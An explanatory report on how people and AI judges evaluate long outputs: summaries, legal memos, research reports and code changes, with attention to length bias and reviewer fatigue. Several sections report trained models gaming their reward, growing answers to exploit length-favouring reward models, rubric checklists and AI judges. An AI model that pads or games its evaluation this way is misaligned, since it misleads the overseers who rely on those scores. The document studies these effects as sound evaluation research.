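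Comparisons did well even though each carries less than one bit of information, while a written summary could carry thousands. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that this is because training a model to imitate text does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. A rater who compares two summaries can penalise the invented fact and ignore the synonym.

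Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied the same choice with newer models, on four tasks that included summaries of Reddit posts. With fewer than 1,000 labels, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mix had a growing share of comparisons, but using no demonstrations gave poor results. For summaries, 5,000 labels with 25% demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 labels with 75%. The main experiments assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, which is nearly true for whole books when raters don't share the reading.

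Few projects could collect enough whole-book labels to go far beyond these thresholds. Wu and colleagues calculate that the time needed for 100,000 labels on split-up books would have covered at most 2,000 whole books. At that scale, their experiment gives no clear reason to prefer comparisons, while the results of Raghavendra and colleagues favour a mixture.

Both thresholds probably depend on the quality of the starting model. Wu and colleagues say that comparisons became more efficient once the model passed a certain level of quality, and a current model may start above that level. A model also learns less from demonstrations if it already writes about as well as the people who supply them.

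A developer can also have an AI model make the comparisons. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that, for summaries of Reddit posts, a human comparison costs $1.30 and an AI-generated one costs about 2 cents, including the candidate summaries. Two of their three models barely improved when trained on up to $1,000 of human comparisons. Even with 10,000 human comparisons, which cost $13,000, all three did worse than the best versions trained on AI-generated data.

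This doesn't show that AI raters judge summaries better. The human comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 dataset, whereas a newer model wrote the summaries in the AI-generated data. Each model also learned to imitate the preferred summaries, so it may have benefited from better examples rather than better judgments. An AI model also judged the results, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. For whole books, the difference in cost would be far larger. At $20 an hour, the rate Wang and colleagues paid their student writers, a comparison that takes 12.2 hours would cost about $244.

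### Long sources and short candidates

The candidate summaries in the book project were short, although the source was long. Even a whole-book summary had at most 384 tokens, or about 290 words, so a rater could read two in under three minutes.

Reading the source material once for several comparisons helps less when the candidates are long. At 250 words a minute, a rater who already knows the source still needs 80 minutes to read two reports of 10,000 words each. If the rater compares every pair among three reports, the reading time falls to 40 minutes per comparison, and with five reports it falls to 20. But the rater would then have to keep 50,000 words in mind, about half the length of a typical novel in the project, and would be much more likely to be overloaded.

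## Lawyers comparing legal documents: quick verdicts and length bias

A busy lawyer may be tempted to skim even a legal memo of a few pages. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal documents and timed each judgment. The lawyers worked fast. Their judgments matched the intended order of quality more often when they compared documents than when they scored each one criterion by criterion against a rubric. A follow-up test suggests that document length was a major reason for this difference.

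### Comparisons against rubrics

The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company. One calls for a chart of the harms a witness described in a deposition, and another for a memo to a company's general counsel about employee share awards in a merger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the outputs. Its prompt listed six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

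The "right" order in this study is therefore the order specified in the prompts. A lawyer with more than 30 years of practice found the differences realistic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. The researchers could have made the levels easier to tell apart, but they didn't want the comparisons to be trivial.

For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one at each level. On one task the lawyer compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed, and on the next scored each output with Harvey's rubric. Both methods took three judgments to order the outputs, so their times are directly comparable.

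| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rubrics did badly largely because their criteria seldom separated the outputs. On the same criterion, an excellent output and an intermediate one scored equally 75% of the time, while the excellent output scored higher 14% of the time and lower 11%. A better rubric might well have done better, so the result is stronger evidence about these rubrics than about rubrics in general. Rubrics also show why one output beat another, which a preference alone does not.

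### Single verdicts and pooled rankings

The lawyers' comparisons look almost perfect by rank correlation but mediocre by the 66.9% figure, which counts individual verdicts. For the rank correlation, the researchers combined all the lawyers' verdicts on a task into one ranking of the three levels, then checked that ranking against the intended one.

Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 verdicts. If each verdict is right with probability 0.669, independently of the others, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons came close to this, ranking good above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%.

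The rank correlation for three levels is also a coarse measure. Without ties, it is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 for anything worse. An average of 0.908 therefore means most tasks had exactly the intended order.

Pooling improved the rubric scores much less, and they ordered only 53% to 60% of the pairs correctly even after averaging. The average of many lawyers' scores converges on whatever the criteria measure, so adding lawyers won't help if the criteria don't track the intended quality.

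In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang pointed out that raters who are right 51% of the time would still produce a rank correlation near 1 if there were enough of them. By the same arithmetic as above, it would take nearly 7,000 independent verdicts on a pair to give the majority of such raters a 95% chance of being right. The rank correlation is the relevant figure for someone who wants to rank a few models and can collect many votes, while the 66.9% is more relevant to someone who relies on a single lawyer's verdict.

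If most lawyers favored longer documents, pooling their verdicts would not remove that bias. Training a reward model on the verdicts would not remove it either, because the model fits one scoring rule to thousands of them.

Agreement between the lawyers would not reveal such a weakness either. Pairs of lawyers who compared the same two levels of the same task agreed 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate the earlier formula gives for raters who are right 66.9% of the time and err independently. But the better output was usually also the longer one, so a lawyer who favoured length would have seemed accurate.

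### Whether the lawyers could have read the documents

Yang and colleagues report the differences in length between outputs, but not the outputs' absolute lengths. The median gap was about 595 words, which suggests outputs of very roughly 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 words at the three levels. At 250 words a minute, reading just the extra words in the longer output would take 2.4 minutes, which is more than the median comparison took.

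But the three pairs came from the same three outputs, so a lawyer had two new outputs to read for the first comparison, one for the second, and none for the third. Reading all three once, about 4,500 words, would take 18 minutes, or 6 minutes per comparison. At the median pace, three comparisons took 5.8 minutes altogether, enough to read about a third of the text, with no time left for thinking or for the source documents, some of which ran to more than 100 pages.

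Multiplying the median by three may understate the total time, since a careful lawyer would spend most of it on the first pair and very little on the last. Even so, the median is too low for every lawyer to have read everything. Half of the comparisons took 1.92 minutes or less, but at most a third of all comparisons were the last of three. So at least a sixth of all comparisons included an output the lawyer had not yet read and still ended within 1.92 minutes. A lawyer reading at 500 words a minute could not finish even a 1,000-word output in that time.

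So the typical verdict was not based on a full read. The instructions may have encouraged this by allowing lawyers to skim or search long source documents, although the limit of 20 minutes per judgment was generous.

The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the work and 64.9% in the faster half. This difference would be expected if reading more helped, but the tasks and the lawyers may also have differed between the two halves. Even so, an experienced lawyer may not need a full read to see that one memo has missed the main issue.

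A lawyer who skims a document can still see its length and layout. The researchers tried to predict the lawyers' choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length, and the number of headings and list items. On tasks not used to fit the predictor, it scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lawyers' choices were therefore moderately predictable from surface features, but this may be only because better outputs tended to have those features.

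### Reversing the length order

To separate length from quality, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality output in some pairs so that the longer output became the shorter one. Lawyers who had already taken part judged the new pairs, which gave 300 matched comparisons.

The analysis needs an assumption about how length works. In its simplest form, the chance that a lawyer prefers the better output is

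original pair: 1/2 + q + l

reversed pair: 1/2 + q − l

l is the effect of length, and q is the effect of all other differences between the outputs. The model assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that q stays the same when the other output is rewritten. Then l is half the difference between the two results. Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the original preference above chance.

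This share may also hold for the full set of comparisons, in which the lawyers preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, 16.9 points above chance. If it does, about 11 of those points would be associated with length and 6 with everything else. The lawyers would then choose the better output only about 45% of the time when the worse one was longer.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two length effects are equal. The change from 66.9% to 45% gives only their sum, about 22 points. If being shorter hurts the better output twice as much as being longer helps it, length accounts for 44% of the original preference. If it hurts half as much, length accounts for 88%.

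The other half of the assumption is also doubtful. A model told to write a longer memo may add useful points, and then the test would count the gain in quality as length bias. It may also add padding that irritates lawyers, and then the test would understate their length bias.

The researchers caution that length and quality may go together in law, because a good memo covers edge cases, exceptions and details. They built some of this link into the outputs by asking for more completeness at the higher levels. Length bias is a preference for the longer candidate beyond what its quality justifies, and quality could justify some or even most of the preferences in the 66%. To find out, someone would have to check whether the extra passages were correct and useful.

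The intended order may not match what every good lawyer wants. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the "better" output only 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have preferred a shorter memo or read less carefully, but seven people are too few to tell.

The length result weakens the case for comparisons over rubrics. Without the part associated with length, the lawyers' comparisons would match the intended order about 56% of the time, barely above the rubrics' 54.2%. This isn't quite a like-for-like comparison, because rubric scores may also contain a length effect, but a holistic sense of legal quality probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. The time saved is also less impressive if the lawyers saved it by judging documents by their length.

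### From a slight preference to longer outputs

A small preference for length among raters can become a large one in the trained model. Singhal and colleagues traced this in 2023 using three sets of preference data and a 7-billion-parameter model. The first set came from people rating answers to general questions, the second from upvotes on technical answers, and the third from an automatic method that produced better and worse versions of dialogue. The table shows the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

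| Data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Tokens before training | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 |
| Technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 |
| Dialogue | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 |

The human raters had the weakest preference for length, but their data produced the reward model whose scores tracked length most closely. A likely reason is that length is easy to learn. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and the pairs they learned to predict with high confidence were mostly those in which the longer answer had won. When raters' verdicts are noisy and the real differences are subtle, a simple feature that raters favor only slightly can become the main influence on a reward model's scores.

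Reinforcement learning then enlarges the edge. In the standard method, a penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its starting version. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known formula for the best possible model under that penalty:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

If raters prefer the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, and the reward model learns exactly that preference, it scores the longer answer ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, higher. With the β of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the formula makes the longer answer about 300 times as likely as the shorter one if the two were equally likely before training. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the calculation shows why a barely visible bias in the ratings can still strongly affect the model's answers.

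For the general questions, 98% of the gain in reward came from a shift towards longer answers, and reward hardly rose among answers of similar length. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. An AI judge preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from ordinary training. The judge may have favoured length, but the target-length answers averaged only 118 tokens, about half the average for ordinary training.

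These models are old, and the direction of the bias can now differ between raters and reward models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still finds that people have a consistent but modest tendency to choose longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, using a prompt that made solutions two to three times longer without changing the answer. An older model did far better when the correct solution was the long one, while the other four did better when it was the short one. The table gives the accuracy of the older model and two of the others before and after a correction that removes the length signal.

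| Reward model | Correct solution short: before, after | Correct solution long: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |

The correction worked well for the two newer models. It left the older one slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the older model's judgments depended almost entirely on length.

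Answers can also get longer when a model is trained with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as the model learned to satisfy more criteria. The growth was linked to criteria that reward including something, which a longer answer has more chances to do, and had almost no link to criteria that reward avoiding a fault. The paper does not establish that the rubrics caused the growth, but a checklist that mostly rewards inclusion gives a model an incentive to write more, and the extra claims may be wrong.

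### Correcting for length

A developer can try to prevent length bias when collecting comparisons, for example by giving raters a length budget, as the book-summary project did, or by having them judge an answer sentence by sentence. If the comparisons already exist, the developer has to correct the data, the reward model or the training.

Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each size of length gap. This worked on the technical questions, where the trained model wrote shorter answers than it had at the start and the AI judge preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On the general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, once length no longer predicted the winner. On the dialogue data, the reward still correlated with length at 0.62.

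Later methods change the reward model instead. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation between length and reward of 0.468, the lowest among the methods it compared, with no loss in the trained model's performance. That correlation is still substantial, though some of it may not be bias, since longer answers are sometimes better.

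The simplest correction during training is to subtract a penalty for each token. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object that a model can then gain by being brief even when its answer is useless. They multiply the reward by a discount instead:

adjusted reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average length is taken over several answers to the same prompt, so hard prompts can still have long answers. With α at 0.1, an answer of average length keeps 91% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 83%. An answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short. In one comparison, answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens without the discount but ended at 1,178 with it, with comparable performance. The analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If a reward were negative, the discount would make longer answers score better,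 so a developer would first have to rescale an ordinary reward model's scores.

Checking a reward model before training may not be enough. The Chinese developer MiniMax used language models as judges for some of its training, and they favored longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that attempts to fix this bias in advance often failed because it reappeared during training. The company therefore monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judges whenever the model began to exploit the bias.

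A length correction can also teach the model a different shortcut. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. This is especially harmful if people then judge the outputs, because raters tend to miss factual errors in confident answers.

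However, the penalty in that experiment was severe. Even the weaker of its two settings subtracted 4 points of reward per 100 tokens. On the usual scale, a 4-point lead means a predicted 98% chance of winning a comparison, and 100 extra tokens would have erased it. A milder penalty might have done less damage.

Lamparth and colleagues' broader criticism applies in any setting. They prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a correction worked or just moved the bias elsewhere, because the trained model writes answers unlike those in the test set. None of the 30 corrections they reviewed was published with the evidence needed to tell. They recommend starting from at least two different models and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the trained models' answers.

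A developer could use length-reversed pairs to check its own raters before any of this training begins. At the lawyers' median pace, 300 such comparisons would take about ten hours and cost $1,000 to $1,500 at the rates Snorkel AI typically paid.

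## Judging long answers and reports piece by piece

Splitting a long judgment into small ones, such as one per sentence, might reduce both length bias and overload, because raters have less opportunity to favour a document for its length and don't have to keep more in mind than they can manage. But it usually takes longer, and raters can only notice some faults by considering the document as a whole.

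### Checking summaries clause by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 summaries, about 200 words each, of short stories and biomedical articles. Raters judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that its source supports everything in it. Three raters scored each summary as a whole. Three raters also judged every clause as supported or unsupported, and the share of supported clauses became the summary's score. The table shows how much raters' scores for the same summary varied, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

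| Source | One overall score | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying allowed | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement is arithmetic. Suppose a rater errs at random on 10% of clauses. A single verdict then has a standard deviation of 30 points, but an average over n clauses has one of

30 / √n

A story summary probably has about 22 clauses, which gives 6.4 points, close to the measured 6.8. Random errors largely cancel out within one summary, as they do when several raters vote. This helps, but it doesn't mean raters judged each clause more carefully.

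Overall scores also vary because one rater may give a 70 where another would give an 85. This matters less in a comparison, since a harsh rater is harsh on both candidates. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order. A developer who collects comparisons should therefore expect a smaller gain than the table suggests.

Raters who judged clause by clause still had to read the source. Krishna and colleagues highlighted the passages that a program had matched to each clause, but raters spotted inserted errors about as well with the highlights (92% accuracy) as without them (93%). The highlights saved time on the first five clauses, but after that raters knew the story, and the median time over all clauses was 48 seconds with highlights and 41 without. Most raters said they had needed to read the whole story.

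The researchers also calculated what would happen if raters judged only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked the summaries in mostly the same order as the full scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89. Some of that correlation is inevitable because the full scores include the same half of the clauses. The standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%, about what the formula predicts for half as many clauses.

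Judging only half the clauses saves a modest amount of time. A typical story takes about 21 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and judging 22 clauses at 41 seconds each takes another 15. If the 41 seconds don't include reading the story, judging half the clauses cuts the total from 36 minutes to 28.

### Why correctness splits better than relevance

Faithfulness suits this method because a rater can check each clause against the source. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried it on other qualities in *CQA-EVAL*. Six physicians judged 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 and a Llama model had written to patients' questions. Each answer went to three of the physicians, who rated it as a whole and, at a different point in the study, rated up to six of its sentences one at a time with the full answer in view.

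| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Kappa for relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Kappa for communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

Where there are two figures, the first uses a three-point rating of each sentence and the second uses yes-or-no verdicts.

A physician can check most factual statements without reading the rest of the answer. For example, one answer correctly said that isotretinoin, an acne drug, is not an antibiotic. But whether a statement is relevant depends on the question and the rest of the answer. When a patient asked what causes ringworm, the doctor's answer ended with a sentence about antifungal treatment. One rater might call that sentence irrelevant because the patient asked only about causes, while another might think that anyone with ringworm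 would want to know about treatment. A rater judging the whole answer doesn't have to decide whether the sentence is relevant, because the answer names the cause.

Omissions are even harder to judge. If an answer about isotretinoin failed to mention that the drug causes birth defects, every sentence could still be correct and relevant, and raters would have no sentence to mark down. This may be why agreement on risks was poor under both methods.

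Even correctness can't be judged entirely piece by piece, because two statements can each look plausible but contradict each other. A report with 500 sentences contains about 125,000 pairs, too many to check separately, so someone still has to read the whole report and remember it.

This explanation is convincing, but the agreement figures are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes raters who guess would use every label equally often. In the sentence-level condition, correctness scores averaged 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the doctors. If these scores are the shares of positive verdicts, raters who assigned verdicts at random at those rates would have a kappa of about 0.87, almost the reported 0.88. The same calculation for relevance gives about 0.2, compared with a reported 0.29.

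Much of the contrast may therefore come from how often raters said yes. The raters may well have been right that nearly everything was correct, but then the study had few errors to test them on. Inserting known errors, as Krishna and colleagues did, would be a better test. When the physicians repeated both kinds of rating on six answers, their correctness ratings matched their earlier ones 86% of the time for individual sentences and 97% of the time for whole answers, though six answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

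Length may also have biased the ratings. The doctors wrote the shortest answers, which scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Llama's longer answers scored 0.93 both ways. The researchers suspect that the physicians rating whole answers mistook length for information. But the raters may also have penalised short answers for leaving something out, which sentence-level ratings of correctness don't measure.

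### Judging a sample and adding up the results

Bologna and colleagues found that scores from three randomly chosen sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six. They conclude that rating three sentences would take about as long as making one overall judgment. That is plausible for their answers, which averaged 106 to 170 tokens (roughly 80 to 130 words) and take about half a minute to read. A 10,000-word report takes 40 minutes to read. Judging only three of its sentences saves little time if the rater still reads the whole report for context, and a rater who skips the rest can't tell what is missing.

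A sample can also miss rare errors. If a rater checks a share f of the sentences and the document has m errors, the chance of missing them all is roughly

(1 − f)^m

Checking half the sentences misses a single error 50% of the time. Checking a tenth misses all of five errors 59% of the time.

Suppose one report of 500 sentences has 5 errors and another has 15. A rater checks 50 random sentences in each, makes no mistakes, and tosses a coin if the counts are equal. The rater will choose the more accurate report only about 75% of the time. However, the wrong choices are random, so they average out over many comparisons. Sampling is therefore more useful for ranking models or training a reward model than for deciding whether a particular report is safe to use.

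The rule for combining the separate verdicts into a judgment of the document can also make length matter again. Under Bologna and colleagues' yes-or-no rule, one incorrect sentence makes the whole answer incorrect. If 1% of sentences are wrong, independently of each other, an answer of six sentences fails 6% of the time and a report of 500 fails 99% of the time. Scoring by the share of correct sentences avoids this but rewards padding. A model with 18 correct sentences out of 20 can raise its score from 90% to 95% by adding 20 trivial but correct sentences.

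### Ranking research reports and scoring them by criterion

A rater can also split a judgment by criterion, scoring the whole document on one at a time. The lawyers' rubric scores followed the intended order less closely than their comparisons did. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, collected both kinds of judgment on reports by AI research agents.

Five experts, four of them in computer science, read sets of three reports and ranked the reports in each set by overall preference, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes on average. For 45 further questions, they also flagged irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered the topic, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims per report. These extra tasks raised the time to 90 minutes per set, adding about 14 minutes per report.

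In the main experiment, two experts gave the same result for 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report 82.9% agreement with half credit for such cases. That can't be right as described, because even half credit for every remaining pair would give only 77.5%. Full credit would fit the reported figure, and would mean that experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs. Agreement was 73% when experts compared the best and worst systems, but 55% when they compared the best two.

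To see whether preferences reflected the criteria, the researchers compared both with a model's scores for the same reports. In each cell below, the first figure is for questions close to the experts' fields and the second is for questions they wrote themselves.

| Model's score | Same result as experts' overall ranking | Same result as experts' score on that criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 32%, 23% | 43%, 55% |
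| Coverage | 25%, 25% | 58%, 60% |
| Citations that support their claim | 53%, 49% | 50%, 51% |
| Claims fully supported by citations | 43%, 49% | 63%, 53% |

The largest gap was in coverage. The model's coverage scores matched the experts' own coverage ratings fairly often, but had almost no relation to which report the experts preferred. Citation quality predicted their preferences better. One expert's rankings followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. No single set of weights would reproduce every expert's overall ranking from these scores, although five people are too few to show how widely experts differ.

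A developer who wants to improve coverage should therefore ask raters about coverage. Overall rankings are still useful for choosing between systems, the only use Hwang and colleagues recommend for them.

Rubrics written for a particular question may predict human preferences better than general ones. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), model judges applied different rubrics to pairs of research reports. With a general rubric, the judges picked the experts' preferred report 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They reached 61% with rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question, and 66% with rubrics from a model trained on the experts' choices.

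### Warning raters about surface features

Lv and colleagues asked 16 experts to choose between paired reports and collected three choices for each of 5,651 pairs. Their guidelines are meant to prevent both skimming and length bias. A rater first notes what the question requires, then reads each report in full without comparing them. The rater then reads the reports again side by side, chooses one and gives a reason.

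Under the guidelines, raters should not assume that a longer report is better, and they should count padding against it. Headings, bold text and bullet points should matter only if they make the report clearer or help it answer the question. Instead of counting citations, raters should check whether they support the claims. To limit fatigue, the project allowed each rater at most 30 pairs a day and at most four hours of work without a break.

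Lv and colleagues encouraged raters to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flagged any pair that took under three minutes, but they don't report how long raters actually took. At 250 words a minute, 15 minutes is enough to read two reports of about 1,900 words each, but leaves no time for the second reading.

Many research reports are much longer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 640 reports with a median length of about 9,600 tokens, or roughly 7,200 words if the text is English. Reading two reports of that length once takes 58 minutes. If Lv and colleagues' reports were near that length, raters could not have followed both the reading instructions and the suggested time, and the three-minute flag would have caught only the most careless raters.

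The experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs (kappa 0.43), which would imply an accuracy of about 83% if their errors were independent. Their agreement doesn't show whether the warnings worked, because raters who all favoured longer reports would also agree. All 16 experts received the same guidelines, which left no unwarned group for comparison. Hwang and colleagues measured time but did not test such warnings.

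A developer could test the warnings by giving them to a random half of its raters and showing both groups pairs in which the shorter report is better. With 300 pairs per group at 15 minutes each, the test would take 150 hours of rating.

### Giving the judgments to a model

Judging every sentence or criterion takes so long that developers often use models as judges, but their judgments can also get worse as answers get longer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), a person and several models labeled 900 answers for factual errors. The three best model judges disagreed with the person on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% or 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens.

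Even the longest of these answers had only 128 tokens, or about 100 words, so the result is weak evidence about reports. Judges could also disagree more often on longer answers without getting worse at checking each claim, because one false detail was enough to make an answer count as wrong, and every added claim was another chance to disagree. If they disagreed on 4.5% of individual claims, they would disagree on answers with four or five claims at about the observed rate. The type of question may have contributed too, since most of the answers cut off by the length limit came from a set of questions about common misconceptions.

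Chen and colleagues tested model judges on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens and found that the judges' accuracy did not consistently fall with length. It tended to fall on three of six datasets, was higher at moderate lengths on another, and showed no clear decline on the other two. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered field simulation at length but gave only a few sentences to orientation. The model judge scored it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Checking each sentence might not have revealed this gap, because most of the sentences could have been accurate and on topic.

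Models may be more useful for checking individual claims, but they can be too lenient. Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers whether the cited sources fully supported each of 80 claims, and compared their answers with those of an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model agreed with the researchers on 69% of the claims, or 75% without one system whose claims the researchers found confusing. In 85% of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all the claims, the model accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected.

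## Reviewing large code changes

A rater can often check a sentence against its source, but whether a line of code is right may depend on something in another file. Programmers have long checked each other's work through code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change, called a pull request, comments on particular lines, and either approves it or asks for revisions. Unlike raters, reviewers judge one change instead of choosing between two, but millions of public reviews show how people cope when the work they are judging spans many files.

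### File order and missed bugs

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects which bugs reviewers find. They wrote a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, and put one bug in the first file and another in the last. One bug denied some customers a discount they were due according to the accompanying comment. The other left out a "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost to the UK. The 106 participants reviewed the change without knowing that it contained bugs. About half, chosen at random, saw the files in one order, and the rest saw them with the first and last files swapped.

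| Bug | Found in the first file | Found in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both bugs together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file. The odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who missed it, so the 64% is not a drop in probability. For the other bug, the missing break, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

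Still, the two results don't differ significantly. Every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, and of the 50 people who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Position therefore seems to matter on average, though the experiment is too small to show how much it matters for a given kind of bug.

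Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most were unaware of any effect. When asked about each bug, about three quarters said its position had not influenced their result. Asking raters whether they read the end of a long candidate carefully may be equally uninformative.

The whole change was only about 250 lines long, which seems unlikely to exhaust anyone. Some reviewers may have felt that they had done enough by the last file. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in larger changes but feared that more participants would give up. They excluded people who left no comments and spent under ten minutes, so the remaining 106 were probably more diligent than average, but 30 of them still found neither bug.

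### More files, fewer comments

The same researchers found that later files also received fewer comments in pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, asked whether later files also needed more repairs. They collected 330,343 pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 projects. They counted a review as having missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to change that file did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash".

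By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, rising to 61.5% in thirtieth position. These rates are high partly because they cover only files that someone later changed again. The trend is tiny, with a correlation of 0.02 between position and later fixes, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation.

The trend also doesn't show that position causes missed bugs. Alphabetical order sorts files by folder, so early and late files may be different kinds of files, and the study did not control for how complex a file was or how often people changed it. A later fix may also repair a bug that was there before the review. But only 42% of reviewers in an earlier survey by the same team said they follow the default order, which would make a real effect harder to see. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence of cause, but only for a small code change.

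The rate of later fixes fell and then rose as pull requests grew. It was over 60% for those with two or three files, about 35% for those with ten, and over 59% for those with twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. The high rate for small changes may also come from troublesome files that go through a series of small, hurried fixes, since the method counts each fix as evidence that the previous review failed. The drop to 35% could come from a few projects that routinely make ten-file changes, because the analysis did not adjust for project. The researchers warn against treating ten files as an ideal.

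The evidence on comments is easier to interpret. With each extra file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%. Going from 5 files to 20 multiplies the odds by

0.913^15 ≈ 0.25

If comments are rare, this decline is roughly what we would expect if reviewers commented on the same number of files regardless of the change's size. Some of it is probably harmless, because large changes often include files with only trivial edits. But it is also consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more files.

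Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after adjusting for the number of files. Comments may still be useful, since reviewers probably comment most on code that already looks risky, and such code may need more fixes even after a good review. But the result undermines the use of comment counts to measure how well someone has checked a change.

### Reviewing what AI writes

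Some reviewers now regularly judge code changes written and submitted by coding agents, which are AI systems that do this work themselves. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such changes in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The researchers think reviewers most likely got into the habit of approving while their workload grew.

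Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. A reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read, so the fall in comments could be due to shallower reviews or better code.

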